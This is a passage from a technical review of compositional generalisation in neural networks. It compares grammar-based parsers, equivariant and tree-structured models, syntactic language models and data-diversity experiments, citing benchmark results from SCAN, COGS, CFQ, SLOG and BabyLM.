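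A comparison with Wei's later parser suggests what hand-written rules contribute. Both systems use BERT-base, nearly the same types and the same training set:

| Category | Learned local rule | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Modified subject | 0.0 | 92.8 |
| Direct-object questions with "give"-type verbs | 0.0 | 96.3 |
| Questions reaching into a "that"-clause | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Clauses inside clauses, depth 5–12 | 100.0 | 17.7 |

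The hand-written rules supplied what training had not covered. In the last row, the learned rule did better, perhaps because it corrects a cell over many steps instead of depending on one decision about each word. This explanation is a guess, and the two systems differ in other ways.

The title's "without hand-written rules" also needs qualifying, because Wei's training targets come from a hand-written parse of each training sentence, so the network learned to imitate rules someone had already written. The restriction to neighbouring words and the use of the same update everywhere are also built-in structure, though milder than a grammar. The network's success with deep nesting supports the view that a modest constraint can lead a network to a general rule, provided the training data include examples of that rule.

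### Earlier hybrids

Liu and colleagues (2021) divided the work between rules and learning differently in LeAR, short for "learning algebraic recombination". LeAR builds a phrase-structure tree for each sentence and assembles the meaning along it. The designers specified the form of the tree, and the network had to find the tree for each sentence. Li and colleagues expect LeAR to have trouble with questions like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", because phrase-structure trees have the same limitation as AM-Parser's trees without crossing links.

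CSL-T5, from Qiu and colleagues (2022), uses phrase-structure trees to generate extra training examples for T5, so the final parser contains no grammar. Moisio and colleagues object that, in practice, such methods succeed by recreating the test sentences and adding them to the training data. If so, the generalisation comes from the grammar, before T5 is trained.

The Sparse Differentiable Tree Machine of Soulos and colleagues has less built in than any parser with a grammar. It has built-in tree operations but no types, word classes or roles, so it must learn from examples that "the cat on the mat" can go wherever "the cat" can, a rule that is built into a categorial grammar.

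### What newer language models score

Wei's 2026 papers still compare against 2023 scores for the sequence models T5 and LLaMA, and there appears to be no published SLOG score for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The case for scale is about what happens as models grow, so a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is a poor test of it.

The closest recent evidence, on COGS and CFQ, comes from Fu and Liu (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They trained two models from 2024, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion, first to imitate correct answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training favours the better ones. One version rewarded only exact matches, and the other also gave partial credit for the right parts and the right pattern.

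| Benchmark | Llama, imitation | Llama, best with reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, best with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of high-divergence splits | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 |

In 2019, networks trained from scratch scored below 20% on CFQ's high-divergence splits. Pretraining a larger model has since raised the score by about 60 points without any grammar.

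The COGS scores are harder to interpret because 86% of COGS is lexical, so scores of 81% to 84% are compatible with hardly any structural generalisation. Li and colleagues reported similar scores for T5, but we cannot tell from the overall score whether the newer models fail on the same sentences.

Fu and Liu found that models trained by imitation tended to produce combinations that were frequent in training, which resembles the errors Li and colleagues saw in T5. When each model could make several attempts at a question, imitation and reinforcement learning gave similar results. The correct answer was often among the imitation-trained model's guesses, and reinforcement learning mostly moved it to the top of the list.

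The method of testing may matter as much as the model. These models learned by adjusting their weights on the benchmark's own training set, and scored under 25% on SCAN's length split. With the right prompting, GPT-3, an older model, solved nearly all of a compositional split of SCAN. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes COGS-QL, a version of COGS with simpler answers for testing large models on examples in the prompt. Testing a current model on SLOG, with examples in the prompt and answers in the simpler notation, would show whether grammar rules still have an advantage.

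## Small models trained from scratch with built-in structure

Wei's SLOG parser depended on BERT, which was pretrained on far more text than SLOG contains. To find out whether built-in structure saves data or parameters, researchers have to train whole networks from scratch, with and without the structure. They have done this on artificial languages, images and ordinary text, and built-in structure helps most where the designer knows the structure exactly.

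### Interchangeable verbs on SCAN

SCAN's verbs are interchangeable. In *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, Gordon and colleagues (2020) built this symmetry into a recurrent network like those Lake and Baroni had tested.

A simple but wasteful way to make any network equivariant is to run it on the command under every relabelling of the verbs, undo the relabelling in each output, and average the results. Swapping "run" and "jump" in the input only reorders the relabelled commands, so the corresponding actions swap in the output. Gordon and colleagues got the same property by tying weights in every layer.

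Their network scored 99.1% on the "jump" test, where the best of Lake and Baroni's networks had averaged 1.2%. It also scored 92.0% on a test of the phrase "around right", which was left out of training. On the length test, where this symmetry cannot help, it scored 15.9%.

Gordon and colleagues had to tell the network which words were interchangeable: the verbs in one test, "left" and "right" in the other.

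### How many examples a symmetry saves

In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) studied a simpler kind of learner, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and its training examples. They proved that when the correct answer stays the same under a finite set of transformations, building in this symmetry is worth as much as multiplying the number of training examples by the number of transformations. Four verbs can trade places in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so 1,000 examples would be worth up to 24,000.

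A factor of 24 is an upper limit on the saving in training examples, because some exchanges of verbs leave a command unchanged. Swapping "walk" and "look", for example, does not change "run and jump". With four verbs, there are 16 commands of this form, and an equivariant learner needs only two of them, so the saving is a factor of 8. "Run and jump" determines its output for the 12 commands with two different verbs, and "run and run" does so for the four that repeat a verb. With 1,000 verbs there are a million such commands, and two examples are still enough.

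This compares the equivariant learner with one that treats every command as a separate fact. A plain network generalises to some extent, so the real saving in training data is smaller. For a fixed set of words, the saving is also a fixed factor, so a plain learner can make up the difference with more data. Experiments on how equivariant models scale test whether it does.

More training data cannot correct a wrong symmetry built into a network. For example, the English verbs "run" and "jump" are interchangeable in "run twice" but not in "run a company", and a network that must treat them alike cannot learn this difference.

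### Separate paths for colour and shape

In an image version of the "jump" test, a network learns from yellow apples and green bananas, then has to recognise a green apple. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models on six datasets to measure this ability. On some datasets, most models were almost perfect when only the full combination was new, such as a small blue cube after training on small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes. They struggled when even pairs of attributes were new. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs generally did worse than models trained from scratch.

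Using a separate network for each attribute beat the best ordinary architecture by an average of 21.38 percentage points. But it increased the number of parameters by 300% to 600%, on tasks with only three to six attributes.

Attribute Invariant Networks are a cheaper compromise. Each attribute has its own first layer and its own final classifier, and all attributes share the layers in between. The colour prediction never passes through the shape attribute's first layer, so a mistake about colour cannot change that layer in training. The extra layers add 6.4% to 16% to the parameters of the standard image network that Camposampiero and colleagues started from. Accuracy on new combinations rose by an average of 23.43 percentage points, though the gain varied a lot between datasets:

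| Dataset | Standard network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

This structure is much looser than an equivariant network's. It controls which errors update which layers, but it doesn't guarantee that the shape prediction stays the same when the colour changes, as Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge. That may be why accuracy on new combinations is still far from perfect. The method also requires someone to list the attributes and label them in every training image.

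Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, argue that some kinds of network are easier to give the right structure than others. An encoder turns an image into a description of its contents. A decoder draws an image from a description, and it can recognise things too, by searching for the description that reproduces a given image. In the simplest case, a decoder draws each part of a scene separately and adds the pictures together. Its picture of a penguin in a desert then has to equal

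(penguin in snow) + (camel in desert) − (camel in snow),

so if it draws those three scenes correctly, it also gets the fourth right. Brady and colleagues extend this to scenes whose parts interact in limited ways.

An encoder needs a more complicated restriction than a decoder does. That restriction depends on the geometry of images outside the encoder's training data, so a designer generally cannot build it in. In the experiments on photorealistic synthetic images, encoders trained from scratch generally did poorly on new combinations, and improving them took large-scale pretraining. Decoders with built-in structure improved without extra data. The proof assumes that real images are generated the way the decoder generates them, which is plausible for rendered scenes and harder to check for photographs.

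### Banyan: trees with 14 parameters

Ordinary text has no clean list of attributes or interchangeable words. Opper and Siddharth (2025), in *Banyan*, build in something more general, the idea that a sentence is a tree of phrases and that the same operation combines the parts at every level. Their model produces a vector for each sentence, such that sentences with similar meanings should have similar vectors. It works as follows:

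1. Each word, or piece of a word, starts as a vector of 256 numbers.
2. The model compares neighbouring vectors and merges the most similar pair into one. In "Homer ate doughnuts", it might merge "ate" with "doughnuts" first, then add "Homer".
3. It repeats this until one vector represents the whole sentence. The order of the merges defines a tree.
4. It then works back down the tree, splitting each vector in two, and tries to predict the original words. Training reduces the errors in these predictions.

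The model is not given the trees. Its word vectors start out random, so its first merges are random too. During training, words that often merge become more similar, which makes the merges more regular.

Banyan also shares identical sub-trees across sentences. "Some are born to sweet delight" and "Some are born to endless night" both contain "some are born to", so the model stores that phrase once, which takes much less memory. On the way back down the tree, the phrase gets one vector from each sentence. The model averages these vectors, so the phrase's representation has to suit every context.

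The merging step is where Banyan saves its parameters. The model treats a vector's 256 numbers as 128 channels of two numbers each, and computes

parent = a · left + b · right + c.

Each of a, b and c is a pair of numbers, one for each position in a channel, and all 128 channels use the same pairs. The values of a and b lie between 0 and 1, so words deeper in the tree contribute less. With a weight of 0.7 at every step, the vector of a word three merges below the top is scaled to about a third of its original size (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Splitting a vector on the way down takes four more pairs, a weight and a constant for each of the two children, which brings the total to 14 parameters.

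The count of 14 covers only Banyan's rules of combination and leaves out the word vectors. A vocabulary of 25,000 pieces, for example, would need 6.4 million numbers. Opper and Siddharth also leave word vectors out of their counts for the other models, so the comparison is fair.

In English, they compared Banyan with several models on eight sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. The RoBERTa in this comparison is a transformer with eight layers and about 10 million parameters, not counting its word vectors. SimCSE is an extra round of training that improves RoBERTa's sentence vectors.

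| Model | Training text (tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Banyan | 10 million | 63.0 |
| RoBERTa with SimCSE | 100 million | 59.0 |
| Sent2Vec, which averages word vectors | 10 million | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | 100 million | 51.1 |
| Self-StrAE, Banyan's predecessor | 10 million | 46.6 |

Banyan beat RoBERTa, a much larger transformer that had trained on ten times as much text. It also did better at retrieving matching questions, but worse on one set of word pairs, SimLex, where it scored 14.7 and RoBERTa scored 29.2. Banyan took under 50 minutes to train on a single GPU and cost about 30 cents.

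The trees account for only part of this. When Opper and Siddharth tested their changes separately, the final model scored 59.9 without the shared sub-trees, only three points lower than with them. Changing the training goal to predicting the original words added nearly eight points. Self-StrAE already built trees but scored below Sent2Vec, which has none.

Banyan's results on low-resource languages are more mixed than the headline claim suggests. Opper and Siddharth trained it on about 10 million tokens in each of nine languages and compared it with far larger multilingual models. One of these, XLM-R, had been trained on two terabytes of text, and they also trained it further on Banyan's texts.

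| Model | Spanish | Telugu | Afrikaans | Hausa | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banyan | 60.9 | 71.6 | 79.4 | 49.7 | 60.0 |
| Paraphrase XLM-R, trained on similarity labels | 71.7 | 58.1 | 76.8 | 22.5 | 59.2 |
| XLM-R with further training | 72.8 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 14.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 66.7 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 6.1 | 53.1 |

Banyan had the best score in four languages: Telugu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Hausa. Its lead in the average depends on Hausa. Without Hausa, Banyan averages 61.3, compared with 61.0 for the further-trained XLM-R and 63.7 for the paraphrase model. Roughly matching these models is still remarkable for one that cost 30 cents to train. The comparison with Llama is less informative, because Llama was trained to predict text, and averaging its internal vectors is a crude way to get a sentence vector.

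These tests measure similarity of meaning, which isn't a direct test of compositional generalisation, and none of them controls which combinations the model saw in training. Banyan's own formula shows how much it could get away with. Every merge is a weighted sum, so the sentence vector is a weighted sum of word vectors plus a constant. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, and the verb merges with its object first, "dogs chase cats" becomes

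0.7 dogs + 0.42 chase + 0.36 cats,

and "cats chase dogs" has the two nouns the other way round. The vectors differ only in how much each noun counts. That is enough to tell the sentences apart, but a model could score well on similarity while paying little attention to who chased whom.

### Language models that write out their syntax

A syntactic language model learns to write a sentence together with its parse tree. "Cats chase mice" becomes

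`(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)`

where S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase. A separate parser adds the brackets to the training text beforehand.

*Transformer Grammars* (Sartran et al., 2022) went further by making attention follow the tree. When the model closes a phrase, the closing bracket can attend only to the parts of that phrase, and later positions can use the closing bracket's vector but not the parts. The model therefore has to compress each phrase into a single vector, much as the operation G in Montague's equation receives only the meanings of the parts. The model in *Pushdown Layers* (Murty et al., 2023) tracks how deeply nested each word is and uses this to steer attention. It did better than earlier structured models on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one, and it predicted ordinary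 text slightly better than a plain transformer.

The brackets also make the text longer, which gives the model more computation per word. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested whether this explains the gains by replacing the real trees with meaningless ones that always branched left or always branched right. The models then predicted text less well and did much worse on syntax tests.

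In October 2026, Wang, Tu and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models on BBC news articles containing about 0.8 billion tokens. One control added a blank "pause" token after every word, and another kept the brackets but shuffled them. The table gives scores on a suite of syntactic generalisation tests, on BLiMP, and on writing summaries after further training.

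| Model | Syntactic generalisation | BLiMP | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 69.8 | 70.8 | 22.0 |
| Pause after every word | 75.1 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled brackets | 76.6 | 67.8 | 21.6 |
| Real brackets, ordinary attention | 81.4 | 81.0 | 22.8 |
| Real brackets, Transformer Grammars attention | 79.2 | 83.3 | 20.2 |
| Pushdown layers | 74.9 | 76.8 | 21.1 |

Extra tokens alone did not improve BLiMP scores, so the gain there came from real syntax. On the other syntax tests, pauses or shuffled brackets produced about half of the gain. The model with the strictest structure, which restricts attention, had an excellent BLiMP score but produced the worst summaries. The best model overall was an ordinary transformer that got its structure from brackets in the text rather than from its architecture.

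These results support the claim about parameters. A plain model with 500 million parameters scored 80.9 on syntactic generalisation and 72.3 on BLiMP. With a fifth of the parameters, the bracketed model matched it on syntactic generalisation and easily beat it on BLiMP. However, the bracketed model had extra information, because the parser that supplied the brackets had learned from news text.

The benefit is mostly limited to syntax. Wang and colleagues trained their largest models, with 1 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. The best bracketed model did better on syntax, but across 11 other tasks, such as answering science questions, it averaged about the same as a plain model with pauses.

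If built-in syntax makes up for missing data, it should help most in languages with little text. In *Syntactic Inductive Bias in Transformer Language Models*, Gessler and Schneider (2023) tested this by adding syntax to pretraining in several ways for Uyghur, Wolof, Maltese, Coptic and Ancient Greek. The results were uneven, and in most cases the methods helped surprisingly little.

### Learning from as many words as a child

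The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on either 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants can build any structure they like into their models, so if a built-in grammar could easily substitute for data, models with one should win.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries changed the architecture or the training goal, and that none of the winners relied on parse trees. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to guess hidden words, which were chosen according to how hard they were to predict. It scored 58.3, compared with 49.1 for a standard GPT-2 model. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden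 ones. Its best version scored 63.0, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2. The amount of computation was not strongly related to the score in either track.

So the learner's design matters a great deal when data are scarce, but the most useful designs are not algebras of roles. The competition's language tasks also measure general ability and include few questions about new combinations. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

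A milder kind of built-in structure is to reuse the same layer at every level of processing, as Banyan applies the same operation at every level of its tree. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) tested this within BabyLM's word limits. They first showed that when data are limited, standard transformers improve with size only up to a point. Beyond it, a larger model fits the training text better but does worse on tests. Repeating a layer avoids some of this problem because it adds computation without adding many parameters.

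| Training text | Model | Parameters | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Best standard model | 28.7 million | 45.1 |
| 10 million words | One layer used 16 times | 27.6 million | 45.8 |
| 100 million words | Best standard model | 1.22 billion | 63.5 |
| 100 million words | One layer used 24 times | 124 million | 61.9 |
| 100 million words | Larger layer used 24 times | 404 million | 63.9 |

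Gülbahar and colleagues found that, when trained on 100 million words, the largest repeated-layer model matched the standard one using a third as many parameters, and the smaller one came close using a tenth as many. The improvement from the same amount of text was under one point and required considerably more computation.

### The price of a specialised bias

Structure that fits one task may be wrong for another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, a study from July 2026, measured this cost by letting the training process find the bias. A transformer contains a few fixed non-linear functions, including the one in each small multilayer perceptron and the one that turns attention scores into weights. Teney and colleagues replaced these with flexible curves and proceeded in two stages:

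1. They trained several models on one task at the same time. The weights learned from one part of the data, and the curves, which all the models shared, learned from another. This kept the curves from fitting the quirks of a particular model.
2. They froze the curves, discarded the weights, and trained a new model from scratch, either on the same task or on a different one.

The first tasks were small exercises, such as adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence and checking whether brackets balance. For every task, the method found an architecture that clearly beat the standard transformer. These architectures learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. On some tasks, they stayed accurate at small sizes where the standard transformer lost accuracy. They were also better at copying sequences longer than any in training, though they did not solve this task.

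The gains mostly disappeared when Teney and colleagues tried each task's architecture on the other tasks. An architecture that suited addition also helped with addition of reversed numbers, but few other pairs of tasks benefited from each other's architectures, and many of the swapped architectures did worse than a standard transformer. A standard transformer is a reasonable choice for all of these tasks, though seldom the best for any one of them.

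On ordinary text and computer code, the specialised architectures transferred well between datasets but helped less. On a collection of simple children's stories, they changed next-token accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size, and mostly by less than one point. The gains were larger on code than on English, perhaps because code's structure is more systematic.

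The search covered only the non-linear functions, so it could not have found a grammar or a tree. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the effects might vanish with more data. They suggest optimising one architecture for several tasks at once, which would show whether a network must lose general ability to benefit from a specialised bias.

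## Whether the amount of data or its variety matters

A training set can grow by adding more examples of the same combinations or by adding new combinations. Suppose a network trains on pictures of coloured shapes, with four colours and four shapes, and sees 100 pictures of each of 8 of the 16 possible combinations. Adding 300 more pictures of each would quadruple the set, but the network would still see only half of the combinations. Adding 100 pictures of each of 4 new combinations would make the set only 50% larger, but the network would see three-quarters of the combinations.

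Larger datasets of text and images usually contain both more examples and more pairings, so the success of large models doesn't show which of the two matters. With artificial data, researchers can change one and hold the other fixed.

### More pictures or more pairings

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained a standard image network from scratch on several sets of simple or computer-rendered images. The images combined two attributes with n values each, and the network saw every value in k combinations during training. With n = 4 and k = 2, it trains on 8 combinations and must then name both attributes in images of the other 8. With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost perfect on the 6 combinations it had trained on but generally much worse on the other 3. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only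 3% to 17%, but accuracy on others fell much further. On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%.

More data did little to help. When Uselis and colleagues set n = 3 and k = 1 and gave the network four times as many pictures, accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is a harsh test, though, because when k is 1, every red object in training might be a square, and more pictures of red squares would not show whether "red" means the colour or the shape.

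Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations rose when they added more colours and shapes without enlarging the dataset, and also when they kept the colours and shapes fixed but trained on more of the pairings. The first experiment used k = n − 1, so the share of the grid used in training also rose, from two-thirds at n = 3 to nine-tenths at n = 10.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, made a fairer comparison using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained small models on four shapes and eight colours, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. For a fixed total, showing more of the 32 combinations raised accuracy on the rest, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently help. With 10,000 images spread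 over three-quarters of the combinations, the models drew all the missing ones correctly.

They then varied the number of colours and shapes while keeping the total at about 15,000 images. Accuracy depended on how many colours each shape appeared with:

| Colours per shape in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 40% |
| 4 | 59% to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Six colours are three-quarters of a palette of 8 but three-eighths of a palette of 16, so a larger grid needs a smaller share of its combinations. This agrees with what Redhardt and colleagues found for their task families.

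Training on varied sizes within a range did not help the models generalise far beyond it. Models trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels correctly drew circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above. Training on eight times as many images did not extend this limit, and neither did using a model with about 14 times as many parameters.

### What variety does inside the network

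Uselis and colleagues also examined the vectors inside their networks. They asked whether a decoder could read the two attributes from the vectors, and whether the vectors were additive, so that

vector(red square) = vector(red) + vector(square).

| Share of combinations in training | Internal vectors | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Attributes hard to read | Chance |
| 25% to 75% | Attributes readable, but vectors only partly additive | 60% to 80% |
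| Over 75% | Strongly additive | Over 90% on most datasets |

Additive vectors allow a large saving. If a network has them, the missing combinations follow from the others by arithmetic:

vector(red triangle) = vector(red square) − vector(blue square) + vector(blue triangle).

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough for a simple classifier to get every other combination right, provided the vectors for the individual values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. Two per value suffice because they link all the colours and shapes in a chain, whereas with one per value nothing connects red squares to blue triangles.

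But the networks became additive only after training on more than three-quarters of the grid, so a network trained from scratch cannot use this shortcut and must get the additive structure from somewhere else, such as pretraining. Uselis and colleagues therefore used two combinations per value to estimate the vectors of pretrained image models, including CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. The best model was more than 90% accurate on at least one attribute in every dataset, but none came close to perfect on everything. The pretrained models beat the networks trained from scratch, and also improved with more combinations.

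One reason may be that real image collections are large but cover combinations unevenly. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", occur rarely or never. The grids are also easier than real scenes because each picture has only one object, so the network never has to work out which colour belongs to which shape.

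### More kinds of phrase

Language has a counterpart to the grid in the modified-subject test from COGS, where training has phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects. Moisio and colleagues first gave a small transformer 60% more training sentences of the same kinds, which left its accuracy on this test at about 2%. Then they added new kinds of noun phrase, always keeping the tested construction out of subject position:

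| Added to the training data, cumulatively | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% more sentences of the same kinds | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone" as a subject | 6.2% |
| The same construction as an object | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented constructions | 92.4% |

Moisio and colleagues call this "type diversity", the number of different constructions that can build a phrase of a given type. A network trained on only one complex noun phrase, always as an object, gets little evidence that the phrase is interchangeable with "the cat". Each further construction that appears as both subject and object is evidence that noun phrases in general can be either. The extra verb tenses add no noun phrases, and their small effect was well within the variation between training runs.

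Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment on 120 variants of SCAN, nearly all about the same size. They held out either a verb or one of two larger constructions and varied how many others of the same type the training data contained. Accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90% in all three cases, and the larger constructions were no harder than the verb. This suggests that structural generalisation looked harder in COGS because its training data have hundreds of nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase.

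The amount of data still matters, because a dataset of fixed size has fewer examples of each construction as the number of constructions grows. With 90 extra verbs in the data, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%.

These results conflict with those from CFQ, where accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Here, adding new constructions raised the divergence, because it made the training set less like the test set, but it also raised accuracy. A high divergence can mean that the test combinations are unfamiliar, or that the training set contains a great deal besides them.

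The training data need not include every full combination of instruction values. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found that a robot policy often failed after training on a few tasks that covered each value separately, but could generalise well after training on 16 tasks that included every pair of values once. For example, if an instruction had three slots with four options each, there would be 64 possible tasks, and 16 would be enough to cover every pair. The paper notes that for longer tasks, the training data may need to cover groups of three or more values.

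### When a new sequence is an old function

These experiments assume that a combination absent from training is new to the network. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, show that this assumption often fails when the parts are functions applied in sequence.

The function sort puts the letters of a string in alphabetical order, and mode returns the most frequent letter. Applying sort and then mode gives the same result as applying mode and then sort, because a single letter is already in order. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences of functions composition equivalent. A network trained on one sequence can get the other right without composing anything.

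Two orders can also be equivalent on only some inputs. For "cabana", the order filter, mode, sort gives "a", and so does mode, sort, filter. For "pepper", the first order gives "e", but the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is "p" and filter removes it.

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of six such functions and tested them on new sequences. Some models, which they call direct, learned only from the final output. Others also learned to write out the result of every step. As a control, they replaced the string functions with six random lookup tables, each swapping every letter for another. Different sequences of these tables almost never compute the same function.

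On the lookup tables, the direct models scored exactly 0%. Even with sequences of two tables, a model trained on 24 of the 30 possible ordered pairs got none of the other six right, and more examples of each pair did not help. When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that does nothing, the direct models became almost perfect. That function makes some sequences equivalent, such as "table 1, nothing, table 2" and "table 1, table 2, nothing".

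The experiments with string functions varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Accuracy on new sequences was 4% or less when none had one, and between 70% and 80% when all did. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output on as little as 1% of inputs. When the threshold was 95% instead, many partial equivalences went undetected, and accuracy was 84% on a split that was supposed to have no equivalents in training.

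Part of the drop in the string experiment may have another cause. Equivalent sequences tended to end with the same functions, so holding whole groups of them out of training may also have changed which functions came last in the training sequences. The lookup-table results are therefore cleaner evidence than the string results.

The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on, with or without equivalences, but did much worse on other lengths. At the trained length, they had practised each step they wrote and could read its result in the text when writing the next one. Both kinds of model got steadily worse as the functions' positions in training differed more from their positions in the test. This is a graded form of the support conditions that Redhardt and colleagues described. Where equivalences existed, step-by-step models sometimes reached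 the right final answer after writing wrong intermediate results.

Pretrained models showed the same pattern. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, did better on the string functions when a larger share of the test sequences had an equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama 3 8B further to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes several solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose substantially when other solutions to the test problems were in the training set, and barely rose when they were not. This held even when they replaced the function names with random strings. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since solutions to the same problem can resemble each other in other ways.

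### What a sum cannot express

A network could complete a grid of colours and shapes after seeing three-quarters of it, but the direct models had seen four-fifths of the pairs of lookup tables and completed none. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, offer a theory that may help explain the difference. They study kernel models, which make predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between a new input and the training inputs. They assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, so a red square is as similar to a red circle as to a blue square.

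Suppose each input has two parts, z₁ and z₂. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that on a training input the model computes

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂),

where f₁₂ is a value for that particular pair. The third term lets the model fit any training data at all. For a pair that was not in training there is no such value, so the model can only compute f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). With more than two parts, it also adds the values of any smaller combinations it has seen.

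Some tasks are impossible in this form. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and a model must say whether two items belong together, giving a positive score if they do and a negative one if they don't. Training includes enough pairs to work out the groups, but not A with C, D with F, A with F or D with C. For these four pairs, the model needs

- f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) to be positive, and
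- f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) to be negative.

Both lines add up to the same total, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F), which cannot be both positive and negative. More examples of the training pairs do not change this. The model can still rank items, because it can give each one a value and subtract one value from another to find which of two items is larger.

Even tasks that a sum can solve may go wrong. In one of them, the model adds two numbers and trains on every pair that contains at least one of p chosen numbers. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that its answers for the other pairs equal the correct sum multiplied by

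m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S, at most 1/2, measures how strongly the model represents the individual numbers as opposed to the pair. If S is 0.4 and training covers only pairs that contain 0, then p is 1, m is 2/3, and the model's answer to 3 + 3 is 4. With p = 3 the answer is about 5.1. The shortfall arises because the model stores part of each training answer in f₁₂, which does not carry over to new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The formula includes the number of rows and columns that training covers, but not the number of examples.

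Another failure is called shortcut bias. In one example, a context signal says which of two features determines the answer. If training leaves out a whole quarter of the feature combinations, the context alone predicts two-thirds of the training answers, and some models rely on it.

Deep networks can change their internal vectors, so the impossibility proof does not apply to them. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested three kinds of image network on tasks that a sum can solve. The networks behaved much like sums, with the same leak and the same shortcut, and scored below chance on the hardest version of the context task. These experiments did not show that deep networks fail on grouping. As in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, cleanly separating the parts did not ensure that a model combined them correctly.

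### Structure supplied through the training data

If the right variety of data teaches a network to compose, a designer can build the structure into the data instead of the network. Lake and Baroni (2023) did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, where they trained a standard transformer by meta-learning. A program generated a new grammar for each training episode, with invented words that stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. The words changed meaning between episodes, so memorising their meanings in one episode did not help in the next.

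On a test with 14 examples and 10 new instructions, 25 people gave the answer the grammar required 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The network's mistakes resembled people's partly because Lake and Baroni trained it on some deliberately wrong answers, at about the rate that people gave them. The method also cut errors to below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test and on the lexical cases of COGS. For these two tests, Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words of the same type, which requires the same knowledge that Gordon and colleagues had built into their equivariant network.

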